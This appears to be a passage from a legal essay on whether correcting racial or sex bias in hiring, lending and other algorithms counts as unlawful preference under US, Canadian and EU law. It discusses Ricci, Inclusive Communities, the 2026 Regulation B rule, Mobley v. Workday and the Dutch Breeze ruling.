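*Ricci* left open whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Court was only postponing "the evil day" when it would have to answer that question. He argued that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government should not be able to make private employers do so. In his view, disparate-impact law does this by pushing employers to examine the racial results of their practices and change the practices because of them.

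The argument is strong against a rule that demands equal results but weaker against the rule Congress enacted, which lets an employer keep a test with unequal results if the test is job-related and no better alternative exists. Scalia also considered the defence that the doctrine helps courts detect hidden intentional discrimination, but thought the provisions were too broad to be justified that way. *Callais* has since narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way, though for reasons specific to voting.

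The Court partly answered this in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit complained that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it required claimants to connect the disparity to a specific policy and said the doctrine should be used to remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

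A court that finds a violation should concentrate on ending the offending practice. Any further order should aim to reduce racial disparities by race-neutral means. Kennedy, again writing for the majority, added that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to promote diversity, and that "mere awareness of race" does not make such an effort unlawful. A lender could therefore replace an arbitrary input that excludes Black borrowers and measure the effect by race. The decision does not support setting different approval thresholds for Black and white borrowers.

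*Inclusive Communities* is the best authority for the view that an AI developer may deliberately use race-neutral tools to reduce a known racial gap, and *SFFA* did not overrule it. But *Inclusive Communities* concerned housing policy, where an agency chooses among neighbourhoods. A court might hesitate to extend it to a choice between two models that would reject different people.

### Who has to find the better model?

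Developers can usually produce many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. They train versions with different inputs and settings, measure each one's accuracy and its gap between groups, and look for one that narrows the gap with little or no loss of accuracy. This takes much less work than writing a new exam for firefighters, so the third stage of a disparate-impact claim could matter much more for software than it did for paper tests.

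Title VII requires the claimant, who rarely has the model or the data, to find a less discriminatory alternative and show that the employer "refuses" to adopt it. An employer that never searched for one can argue that it had nothing to refuse. An employer that searches and then keeps the more discriminatory model has created evidence against itself. A cautious employer therefore has some reason not to search, even though it would need the results to justify a correction under *Ricci*.

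Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that when two models are equally accurate, the law should favor the one that relies less on proxies for a protected characteristic. He imagines a bank that predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint accounts, which are useful only because they reveal who is divorced. Under his test, if another input predicted default equally well and revealed less about marital status, the bank should have to use it.

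Fagan thinks this test suits both disparate-impact law and strict scrutiny after SFFA, because both require a decision-maker to use a better means when one is available. A university that used zip codes and parents' income to raise its share of Black students would have to meet the same test as a bank whose inputs excluded Black borrowers. Because it applies to both, the test is easier to defend than a rule requiring developers to choose whichever model selects more members of a disadvantaged group.

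Fagan's own example shows how rarely the choice will be so easy. In it, marital status fully explains who defaults, and the bank finds that military service, which is unrelated to marital status, does too. That is impossible, because two unrelated traits cannot each fully explain the same result. Fagan concedes in a footnote that such a discovery is unlikely. Most real choices involve giving up some accuracy. For those, he suggests that lawmakers cap how much influence proxies may have as courts and developers learn more, but he leaves open how much accuracy to give up.

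The test also evaluates a model by its inputs, while a disparate-impact claim begins with the model's results, so the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, the colorectal cancer model that used race directly would do badly on a test of proxy power, yet it estimated Black patients' risk better than the model without race.

Fagan would leave the burden of proof on plaintiffs, who would have to search for a better model, as long as they can get the testing data. He doubts that defendants would search honestly for a model that might cost them money. His doubt is reasonable, but his proposal depends mostly on access to the data, because an applicant who sees only a rejection email cannot propose a better model.

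### The federal government stops enforcing

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using the theory. The EEOC's guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software has also disappeared.

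An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991. Workers can sue under those provisions after filing a charge with the EEOC, even if the agency does not support their claim. The excuse in *Ricci* also survives, because it depends on whether the employer would be liable, and a private plaintiff can establish that. Claims are now less likely, however, because few rejected applicants can pay for the statistical work that a federal investigation used to provide.

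The federal retreat from disparate impact has more effect where the duty existed only in regulations. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which apply to organisations the department funds, such as police forces. Private individuals have had no right to sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so when an agency repeals its rules, nobody else can enforce the duty.

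### The 2026 credit rule

Lending has changed the most. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised an "effects test", meaning disparate-impact liability, since 1977. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed that test with effect from July 21, 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability.

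The bureau relies on the text of the Act, which, unlike the provision of Title VII at issue in *Griggs*, contains no language about the effects of a practice. The bureau acknowledges that a Senate committee told courts in a 1976 report that they were free to consider effects and named *Griggs* as a guide, but it gives priority to the Act's wording. The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that regulators of both parties accepted the effects test for nearly 50 years, while Congress repeatedly amended the Act without rejecting the test. This history is persuasive, but the current Supreme Court generally gives more weight to text than to committee reports, so the bureau has a good chance of winning there.

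Under the rule, a lender no longer violates Regulation B merely because its model rejects Black applicants more often. The lender also loses an excuse for correcting the model, because it can hardly show a strong basis for expecting liability under a test that the regulation rejects. The new official commentary also treats a neutral input as discriminatory if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. "Advantaging" covers a lender that adds an input mainly because it will raise Black applicants' scores. A lender that drops an input because it predicts repayment poorly has a much better defense, even if Black applicants benefit.

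Regulation B already restricted the most direct corrections. A lender may use age as an input to a statistically sound credit score if the score does not count old age against the applicant, but it may not use race or sex. So a lender can adjust its score to favour elderly borrowers but not women.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, the closest US relative of Canada's ameliorative programs. The Act states that refusing credit to someone outside such a program is not discrimination. Under the old regulation, a bank could write a plan for a group that would probably not get credit on its ordinary standards, or would get it on worse terms, and could limit the program to people who shared a race or sex. A bank might, for instance, have offered Black first-time buyers mortgages with a lower credit-score requirement. For programs run by for-profit lenders, the new rule:

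- forbids using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible;
- covers only people who would not get the credit at all, so that worse terms are no longer enough; and
- where a program uses another protected characteristic, such as religion, requires evidence that each participant would have been refused credit because of it.

The last condition is the opposite of the approach in *Kapp*, where it was enough that the bands were disadvantaged as a group. A Canadian bank can still run a program for women borrowers under section 16 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, but a for-profit American bank cannot limit a special purpose credit program to women. The restrictions do not apply to nonprofit programs or programs authorised by statute. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau has also withdrawn its 2020 advice on setting up these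 programs.

The rule is in force for now, but two lawsuits challenge it. On May 27, 2026, two fair-housing and community-investment groups sued in Washington, D.C. Two companies specialising in fair-lending compliance joined them (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026). These companies presumably have a commercial interest too, since lenders will buy less testing for a liability that no longer exists. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and the written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

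Even if the plaintiffs win, race-based programs will remain risky, because section 1981 has no exception for special purpose credit programs.

Borrowers still have other disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and home-equity loans. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not end claims under the Act, because *Inclusive Communities* interpreted the statute itself. For car loans and credit cards, borrowers depend largely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law.

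State law can still require correction, but it offers a weaker excuse for using race to make that correction. In *Ricci*, the Court had to reconcile two parts of the same federal statute. A lender that used race to avoid a state claim would instead face a federal prohibition that takes priority over state law. Replacing the faulty input with a neutral one would be much safer.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

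The most closely watched private suit concerns software from Workday, which many large companies use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' theory that the software learns from employers' existing workforces and reproduces their biases. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution that researchers have used to test language models for racial bias. Workday denies the allegations.

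The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. Workday is not the applicants' employer, but she accepted that it could be liable as its customers' agent because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In June 2026, she also let claims under California's employment statute proceed. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), Workday can be directly liable under that statute for its own conduct, even when the applicant lives elsewhere, because it allegedly runs the tools from California.

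Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" protected characteristics such as race. This is a good response to a disparate-treatment claim, but it does not answer a disparate-impact claim, which assumes that the practice is neutral.

The plaintiffs' harder problem is proving that the software caused anything. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 sue together, and more than 15,000 have joined. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to certify broader classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections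 from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, it will badly damage the plaintiffs' case at the first stage, though similar stories of rejection are much weaker evidence than similar rejection rates. The data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

The legal risk of correcting a bias would also differ by claim. Age claims fall under a separate statute and are harder to win than Title VII claims, because an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. But that statute does not let younger workers sue because an employer favoured older ones, and federal disability law does not let people claim discrimination for lacking a disability. Workday's customers could therefore correct a bias against older or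 disabled applicants without facing a reverse-discrimination claim under either statute. If they corrected for race or sex, the applicants who lost places could sue under Title VII.

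## Is removing bias from a model differential treatment at all?

Applicants who sue one of Workday's customers for correcting a model have to show that the correction treated them worse because of their race or sex. This requirement matters less in Canada, where an employer can defend a correction as compliance with human rights law or as a special program. It may decide the case in the United States, where an employer has to meet the demanding tests for affirmative action if it preferred a racial group, but needs no special justification if it only repaired its model.

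### The argument that correction is preference

The argument for treating corrections as affirmative action has four premises:

- The developer uses group data to change the model's results.
- When places are limited, the change takes places from some applicants and gives them to others.
- Those who lose places do so because of the group they belong to.
- US law requires a special justification for such a loss, however good the developer's reasons.

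Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, begins with an imaginary city that promotes firefighters using a written test and a field test, each worth half the marks. The city finds that the written test predicts success for white candidates but not for others, and that the field test does the reverse. It wants the written test to count for 75% of a white candidate's mark and 25% of anyone else's. This would presumably make the exam more accurate for both groups, but Title VII prohibits adjusting test scores by race. Bent then asks whether the prohibition would still apply if a machine-learning model set the weights.

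Disparate treatment requires intent, and a model has none. If an employer tells a model only to pick good employees and the model comes to rely on race, the employer might escape liability because no person chose that result. Bent argues that a fairness constraint does involve intent, because a person tells the model to pick good employees subject to a condition about race. Bent still thinks the employer should win, and that its most promising defence is that the constraint is voluntary affirmative action of the kind the Supreme Court allowed in *Weber*.

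Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, make the equivalent argument about public bodies under the Constitution. They compare group cut-offs with the University of Michigan admissions system that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Michigan scored applicants out of 150 and gave 20 points to members of underrepresented minorities. Suppose a public lender finds that, among people who would repay a loan, Black applicants are less likely than white applicants to get one. It could equalise their chances by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants. But lowering one group's cut-off by 20 points has the same effect as adding 20 points to each member's score, as Michigan did.

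Ho and Xiang doubt that such a method would be lawful even if it were accurate. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), evidence showed that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women, but the Court still struck down a higher drinking age for men. Courts apply a more lenient constitutional test to sex than to race, so a lender that relied on accurate racial statistics could expect to fare worse. Using race as only one of many inputs would not help either, since Michigan had also considered grades, test scores and personal statements.

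They base their own defence of corrections on the case law on government contracts, including *Croson*. An agency would measure how much of a gap its own past discrimination had caused, and correct only that much. For example, Michigan might have justified its 20 points by showing that its preference for the children of alumni put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. *SFFA* left this remedy open, but only for discrimination that broke the law, so a preference for alumni's children probably would not qualify.

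### Kim's argument that nobody loses an entitlement

Pauline Kim disputes the premise that applicants who lose places do so because of their race. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, she points out that many different models can do the same job equally well. A designer has to decide what to predict, which records to use, how to handle missing values and what type of model to train. Even with those choices fixed, training on a different random sample of the same data changes some people's results, and removing one person's record does too, surprisingly often. An applicant may therefore succeed under one model and fail under another that is just as accurate, before anyone has considered race.

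Kim concludes that no single model is the natural baseline. To decide whether a correction kept someone from getting an interview, a court would have to know which model the employer would otherwise have used, and that question may have no answer. Even if it does, the applicant has no right to be judged by a biased model. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a designer who stops using those ratings removes an advantage that white applicants should never have had.

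Kim finds support in recruitment cases. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man sued after his employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool of qualified applicants and then hired a woman. A federal appeals court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified applicants is not a harm that discrimination law recognises. Kim considers changing a model similar because it alters everyone's odds without deciding anyone's application by race.

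A model that uses race when it scores people is harder to defend this way. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested finding causes by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A plaintiff could do this by changing only the race in her own record and running the model again. Kim considers this the wrong comparison, because the relevant legal question is about the designer's decision to use race, which may not affect everyone in a racial group the same way. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for Black defendants, a model that accounts for this will affect members of each group differently depending on their housing. Kim's point is reasonable for the group as a whole, but an individual whose result changes when only her race changes has simple and persuasive evidence.

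The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kim accepts that designing a model to give each racial group a fixed share of places would probably be unlawful, and that Ho and Xiang may be right about group cut-offs. She objects mainly that they and Bent treat almost every use of race in design alike. Cut-offs are an unusually clear case because the scores stay the same, so anyone can list the people who scored between the two cut-offs. When a designer changes what a model predicts, no such list exists unless someone also builds the model the designer rejected.

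Kim also warns that employers will avoid testing their models if every correction needs a special justification, and that agencies won't gather the evidence of their own past discrimination that Ho and Xiang's approach requires. These are good reasons to favour her view, but they don't show that a particular correction left nobody worse off because of race. That is easiest to show where people aren't competing with each other. For example, a court that stops overestimating the risk that Black defendants will reoffend doesn't have to jail white defendants in their place.

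### Three mistaken beliefs about neutrality

*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about European Union law, where affirmative action is called positive action. The EU's Court of Justice allows employers to prefer women in hiring only to break ties between similarly qualified candidates, and only if a man's individual circumstances can still change the outcome. Few fairness constraints could meet that standard. Weerts and colleagues think many do not have to, because people who call them positive action often assume that the uncorrected system is neutral. They identify three forms of this assumption, which they call neutrality fallacies.

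Training data can reflect human prejudice. Nobody can measure ability or criminal behaviour directly, so a model predicts something on record instead, such as past hiring decisions or arrests. If recruiters were slower to see ambition in women than in men, a model trained on their decisions will reproduce that prejudice. Weerts and colleagues argue that if the recruiters' bias was discrimination, so is the model's, and that correcting it is a way of avoiding discrimination.

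Predictive models are not necessarily neutral. Training usually minimises errors across the whole dataset, so a simple model may fit the majority well and a minority badly. Heart disease, for instance, can present differently in women and men. Including each patient's sex in a clinical model's inputs may improve its detection of the disease in women without making it worse for men, in which case it disadvantages nobody.

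The last is that decisions based on accurate predictions are neutral. Austria's employment service used a model to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and gave less support to those with the best and the worst prospects. The service called this objective, but Sweden uses similar predictions to give more support to people with the worst prospects.

Correcting bad data or uneven accuracy repairs a fault in the model, but the Austrian example shows only that someone chose a policy. An agency that replaces one policy with another that favours a particular group may still be preferring that group, and Weerts and colleagues accept that an explicit preference of this kind could be positive action. They also say that the line between avoiding discrimination and positive action depends on a baseline that somebody has to choose. The need to choose a baseline weakens the claim that a correction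 departs from a neutral starting point as much as the claim that it restores one.

### The dating app Breeze

In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose decisions are advisory, had to apply this distinction to the dating app Breeze. According to de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025), Breeze has about 30,000 monthly users and shows each only a handful of profiles a day, so someone whom its algorithm rarely shows has few chances of a date. The algorithm learns from profile text and users' past likes, and has no access to photos or information about ethnicity.

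Some users told Breeze that their suggested matches lacked ethnic diversity, and the company came to suspect that the algorithm was showing dark-skinned users less often. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze looks to fix its discriminatory AI* reports that Breeze analyst Thomas Crul worried that levelling the results could itself count as a forbidden preference. Breeze asked the Institute what it was allowed to do.

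The Institute found indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Because Breeze had offered no justification for it, the company was both allowed and required to correct the algorithm. The Institute also held that raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match to correct the discrimination was not preferential treatment, because it would make their position more equal, not privileged. The Institute did treat Eindhoven University of Technology's 2019 policy of reserving all academic vacancies for women as a preference. It found the policy unlawful and approved it only after the university limited it to disciplines in which fewer than 35% of staff were women.

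*Breeze* is strong official support for Kim's view, but the Institute did not test the facts. It accepted the company's assumptions that people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group and that the algorithm favours popular profiles. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that establishing that dark-skinned users were at a disadvantage would require statistical analysis. They also think Breeze might have been able to justify the algorithm if it had tried.

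The ruling also does not distinguish between correcting an algorithm's errors and offsetting users' preferences. Recommendation algorithms tend to show popular items more often than their popularity warrants. If Breeze's algorithm did this, reducing the excess would correct an error. But if dark-skinned users would get fewer likes anyway because of other users' preferences, a low predicted chance of a match may be accurate. Showing dark-skinned users more often would then offset those preferences, which the Institute said users are free to have. Since each user sees only a few profiles a day, every extra appearance for one person displaces someone else.

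The Institute has continued to treat correction as a duty. It found that Facebook showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that its owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). But *Breeze* does not allow every method of correction. According to *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, an algorithm discriminates directly if one of its variables explicitly refers to a protected group, unless the law makes an exception. A developer who corrected an algorithm by giving it each user's ethnicity would therefore need such an exception, even though Breeze's duty was to prevent indirect discrimination.

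### Choosing the model that favours one group

Suppose the employer with 200 applicants trains ten equally accurate models, which give group B anywhere from 28 to 40 of the 80 interviews. It picks the model that gives B 40 interviews because it wants more people from B. No applicant from A was entitled to a different model. If the lack of a baseline excuses this choice, it also excuses picking the model that gives B 28 interviews out of a preference for people from A, because no applicant from B was entitled to a different model either.

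Kim would not excuse an employer that set out to exclude B. She says a designer who uses racial data to find proxies for a disfavoured group, and then builds a model to exclude its members, is discriminating even if the finished model does not use race as an input. Motive therefore matters even when a model is neutral on its face, and because US law also protects majorities, Kim has to explain why wanting to help B is different from wanting to disadvantage A.

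She could rely on the distinction between adopting a neutral measure because of its harm to a group and adopting it in spite of that harm. The distinction would protect an employer that drops an unreliable input and accepts that A will lose some interviews. The argument is less convincing when the employer chooses a model only because it selects more people from B, since every interview the model adds for B is taken from A.

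One of Kim's best precedents also suggests this limit. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld a law that helped small businesses whose owners had experienced racial or ethnic prejudice. Congress had passed the law with racial discrimination in mind, but the court found no racial classification in it, because the law did not presume that members of any particular race qualified. Congress had set a criterion that people of any race could meet. An employer that chooses among ten equal models by how many people from B each one selects has no criterion apart from the racial result.

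Uncertainty about individual results helps such an employer less than Kim suggests. Suppose an applicant from A would get an interview under six of the ten models, but not under the one the employer chose. She cannot prove that she would have been interviewed, but she can argue that the employer took away a good chance of an interview because of her race. An employer that held a lottery to reject one in ten women would be discriminating against all of them, even though most would not be rejected. Title VII also lets a plaintiff win by showing that race was a "motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if other factors motivated it too. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, that only limits the remedy.

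The employer would have a stronger legal position if it chose between equally accurate models using a rule that did not depend on who gained. Under Fagan's proposal, for example, it would choose the model that relied least on proxies for a protected characteristic, which would sometimes help A and sometimes B.

### Repairing a measurement and offsetting an injustice

Kim says both that there is no correct model and that a biased model gives white people an unfair advantage. To call an advantage unfair, she needs a standard of fairness. When a model mismeasures people, that standard comes from the employer's own purpose.

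Suppose two applicants would do a job equally well, and the cut-off score is 68. The applicant from group A scores 70, but the applicant from group B scores 66 because one of the model's inputs understates her ability. If the employer replaces that input, both score 70. An applicant from group A who scores 69 may then lose the last place to her, but she would do the job better. The employer has not preferred anyone by race, because an accurate model would have produced the same result from the start.

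Kim cites a footnote by Justice Lewis Powell in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978) that supports this reasoning. Powell wrote that if a university considered race only to cure established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance, "it might be argued that there is no ...". The wording is tentative, and Kim notes that the footnote has attracted little attention. The footnote also covers only "established" inaccuracies, so a developer who merely suspected an error could not rely on it.

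Now suppose the applicant from B scores 66 because earlier employers refused to hire people from her group, leaving her with less of the experience the job requires. Her score is accurate. If the employer raises it to 70, she ranks above the applicant from A who scored 69 and would do the job better, at least at first. There may be good moral reasons for doing this, and Canadian law would often allow it as a special program. But the employer is departing from its own standard to make up for what other employers did, so it is hard to deny that it has preferred her.

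Kim gives the example of a model that accurately predicts more defaults among Black borrowers because discrimination in the labour market has reduced their pay. She leaves open whether lenders may fairly rely on such a prediction. She uses "bias" for any racial gap, whatever its cause, so her claim that removing bias need not favour anyone is convincing for only some of those gaps.

Developers often cannot tell from their data which kind of gap they have. Weerts and colleagues point out that a dataset looks the same whether it records people incorrectly or accurately records an unequal society, so a developer needs outside evidence. Ho and Xiang give the example of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed separate risk assessments for men and women because women's recorded rates of reoffending are lower. If courts are more lenient towards women, part of that difference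 is an error in the records, and a separate assessment for women would preserve the leniency. A developer who did not know how the records were produced could therefore introduce bias while trying to correct it.

Even when a disparity has an unjust cause, the measurement may also be wrong. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that gives applicants credit for elective computer science courses. Minority students have taken fewer of these courses, partly because they felt alienated by the curriculum, and for them the number of courses is a weak predictor of job performance. The company has counted the courses correctly but is mismeasuring ability, so giving the count less weight for these applicants would correct an error. If the courses predicted performance equally well for everyone, the same change would instead offset an injustice.

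Equalising selection rates does not account for this difference. Weerts and colleagues note that it assumes mismeasurement explains the whole gap and does not identify which people the model got wrong, so it can overcorrect and become positive action. *Big Data Affirmative Action* proposes algorithms that would measure the harm discrimination has done and adjust human decisions by that amount, "but going no further". This limit is sensible, but its value depends on how accurately the harm is measured.

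In the United States, even a correction that fixes a real error can be unlawful if the developer makes it by sorting people by race. Title VII forbids Springfield's two sets of weights for this reason, even though they would make such a correction. Courts have been more flexible about sex in physical tests. Bent notes that they have allowed employers to require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women, reasoning that the two standards are equally demanding. For race, Springfield would be much safer replacing the written test with one that predicts success for every candidate.

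## Which technical corrections fall on which side of the line?

In the United States, a correction generally becomes harder to defend the more directly it uses group membership. A city that replaces a test because it misjudges some candidates can defend its choice much more easily than one that keeps the test and weights the scores by race, even if the two exams end up equally accurate. In Canada, legality depends less on the method and more on whether the correction relieves a real disadvantage.

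Some of the legal rules are firm, but how they apply to a particular technique is mostly inference. In the United States, governments must satisfy strict scrutiny to classify people by race, Title VII forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, and lenders may not use either trait as an input to a credit score. In Canada, governments and employers may run programs for disadvantaged groups. But Pauline Kim found no case law directly on corrections to algorithms when she wrote *Race-Aware Algorithms*, and the leading Canadian decisions concerned standards that nobody had corrected.

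Suppose the employer with 200 applicants tries three corrections. Its uncorrected model picked 50 people from group A and 30 from group B. Removing the input that mismeasures B gives 45 and 35, training the model under a fairness constraint gives 44 and 36, and using separate cut-off scores for each group gives 40 and 40. B's selection rate rises from 0.60 times A's to 0.78, 0.82 and 1.00 times A's, respectively. Because A's rate never falls below B's, people from A have no disparate-impact claim over any of these models. They would have to argue disparate treatment, that the employer took interviews from them because of their group.

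### Two definitions of a fair result

Most fairness constraints are meant to equalize selection rates or error rates between groups. In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, Ŷ = 1 means the model selects the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well. P is a proportion, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

Demographic parity requires the model to select the same proportion of each group:

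P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of this condition.

Equalized odds requires the model to treat equally suitable people alike, whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

This criterion requires that suitable applicants have the same chance of selection whether they are from A or B, and it requires the same for unsuitable applicants. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for suitable applicants. Ho and Xiang illustrate it with lending, where everyone who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one.

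The two definitions usually conflict. Suppose 60 of A's 100 applicants would do the job well, compared with 40 of B's 100. A model that picks 65% of the suitable applicants and 15% of the unsuitable ones in each group satisfies equalized odds. It selects 45 people from A for interviews (39 suitable and 6 unsuitable) and 35 from B (26 suitable and 9 unsuitable). Removing the faulty input could therefore achieve equalized odds even though the selection rates still differ. To satisfy demographic parity as well, the model would have to pick suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would be no better than choosing at random.

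Demographic parity is the riskier goal in the United States, because a fixed proportion for each group looks like a quota. An employer can explain its use of equalized odds as a way to find good workers. But the employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. And if supervisors' ratings are biased, a model can satisfy equalized odds as measured by those ratings and still turn away good applicants from group B.

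### Repairing and rebalancing the data

A developer can correct false records, collect more records from one group, or give that group's records more weight in training. Kim thinks these steps should raise no legal concern, since they fix a flawed process without deciding anyone's application by race. She notes that the Supreme Court seemed to approve when New Haven oversampled minority firefighters while designing its promotion exam. One of her examples is a food-safety model that sends inspectors to Asian restaurants too often because it relies on customer complaints and online reviews, which reflect stereotypes about cleanliness. A city that stopped using those complaints would have better evidence of where food is unsafe.

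In Canada, this kind of repair looks like ordinary compliance. *Ewert* required the prison service to find out whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. An organisation that discovers false records can hardly be at fault for correcting them, though people from B may still have a complaint if the repair doesn't work.

Rebalancing training data can go beyond correcting errors. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) mentions an early method that changes some of the disadvantaged group's unfavourable training labels to favourable ones. If recruiters wrongly rejected those people, the new labels are more accurate. But if the developer keeps changing labels until the selection rates match, the changes serve to reach demographic parity, and an American court could well see them that way. The developer therefore needs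 evidence that the new labels are more accurate than the old ones.

### Changing what the model predicts

The best-documented example of a new prediction target involves an American health-care algorithm that used future costs to measure medical need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used the commercial algorithm to find patients for a program offering extra nursing and appointments. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

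At the automatic cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The doctors' judgment corrected very little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

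The researchers then trained three new models without using race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Each model was best at its own task, but by smaller margins than these differences in the share of Black patients. For instance, the patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while those ranked highest by the chronic conditions model accounted for 12.1%.

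The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

The study predates *SFFA*, but changing what a model predicts is still among the easiest corrections to defend in the United States. Kim considers it clearly lawful because nobody's race affects how the model scores them. The defence is weaker when the original target suits the organisation's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, since the program was partly meant to save money. If a hospital mainly wants to save money, predicting illness instead is a change of policy, and a White patient who loses a place in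 the program could argue that the hospital made the change because of race.

Canadian law may require an employer to change a model's target. Suppose a model selects applicants who resemble past hires, and this shuts out women. If a better measure of performance is available at reasonable cost, the employer would have trouble justifying the old target under *Meiorin*.

### Dropping an input

In the example, removing an input and retraining the model moves five interviews from group A to group B. The applicants from A who lost interviews would argue that the employer compared results by race and removed the input because it disliked what it saw. The employer would reply that the input made its assessments inaccurate and that it now assesses everyone the same way. If the employer has test results showing this inaccuracy, it should have the better argument under *Ricci*'s passage on designing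 a fair test, though no court has applied that passage to a model.

The employer's position is weaker if the input was accurate. Kim discusses a model that predicts reoffending partly from whether a person's relatives have been in trouble with the law. She thinks a developer may drop this input because people cannot choose their relatives and because the records may reflect discriminatory policing. These reasons apply to anyone, even if race prompted the developer to look for them. Kim is less certain about software that automatically deletes inputs until the racial gap is small enough, because the developer may have no reason for a deletion except that it narrows the gap.

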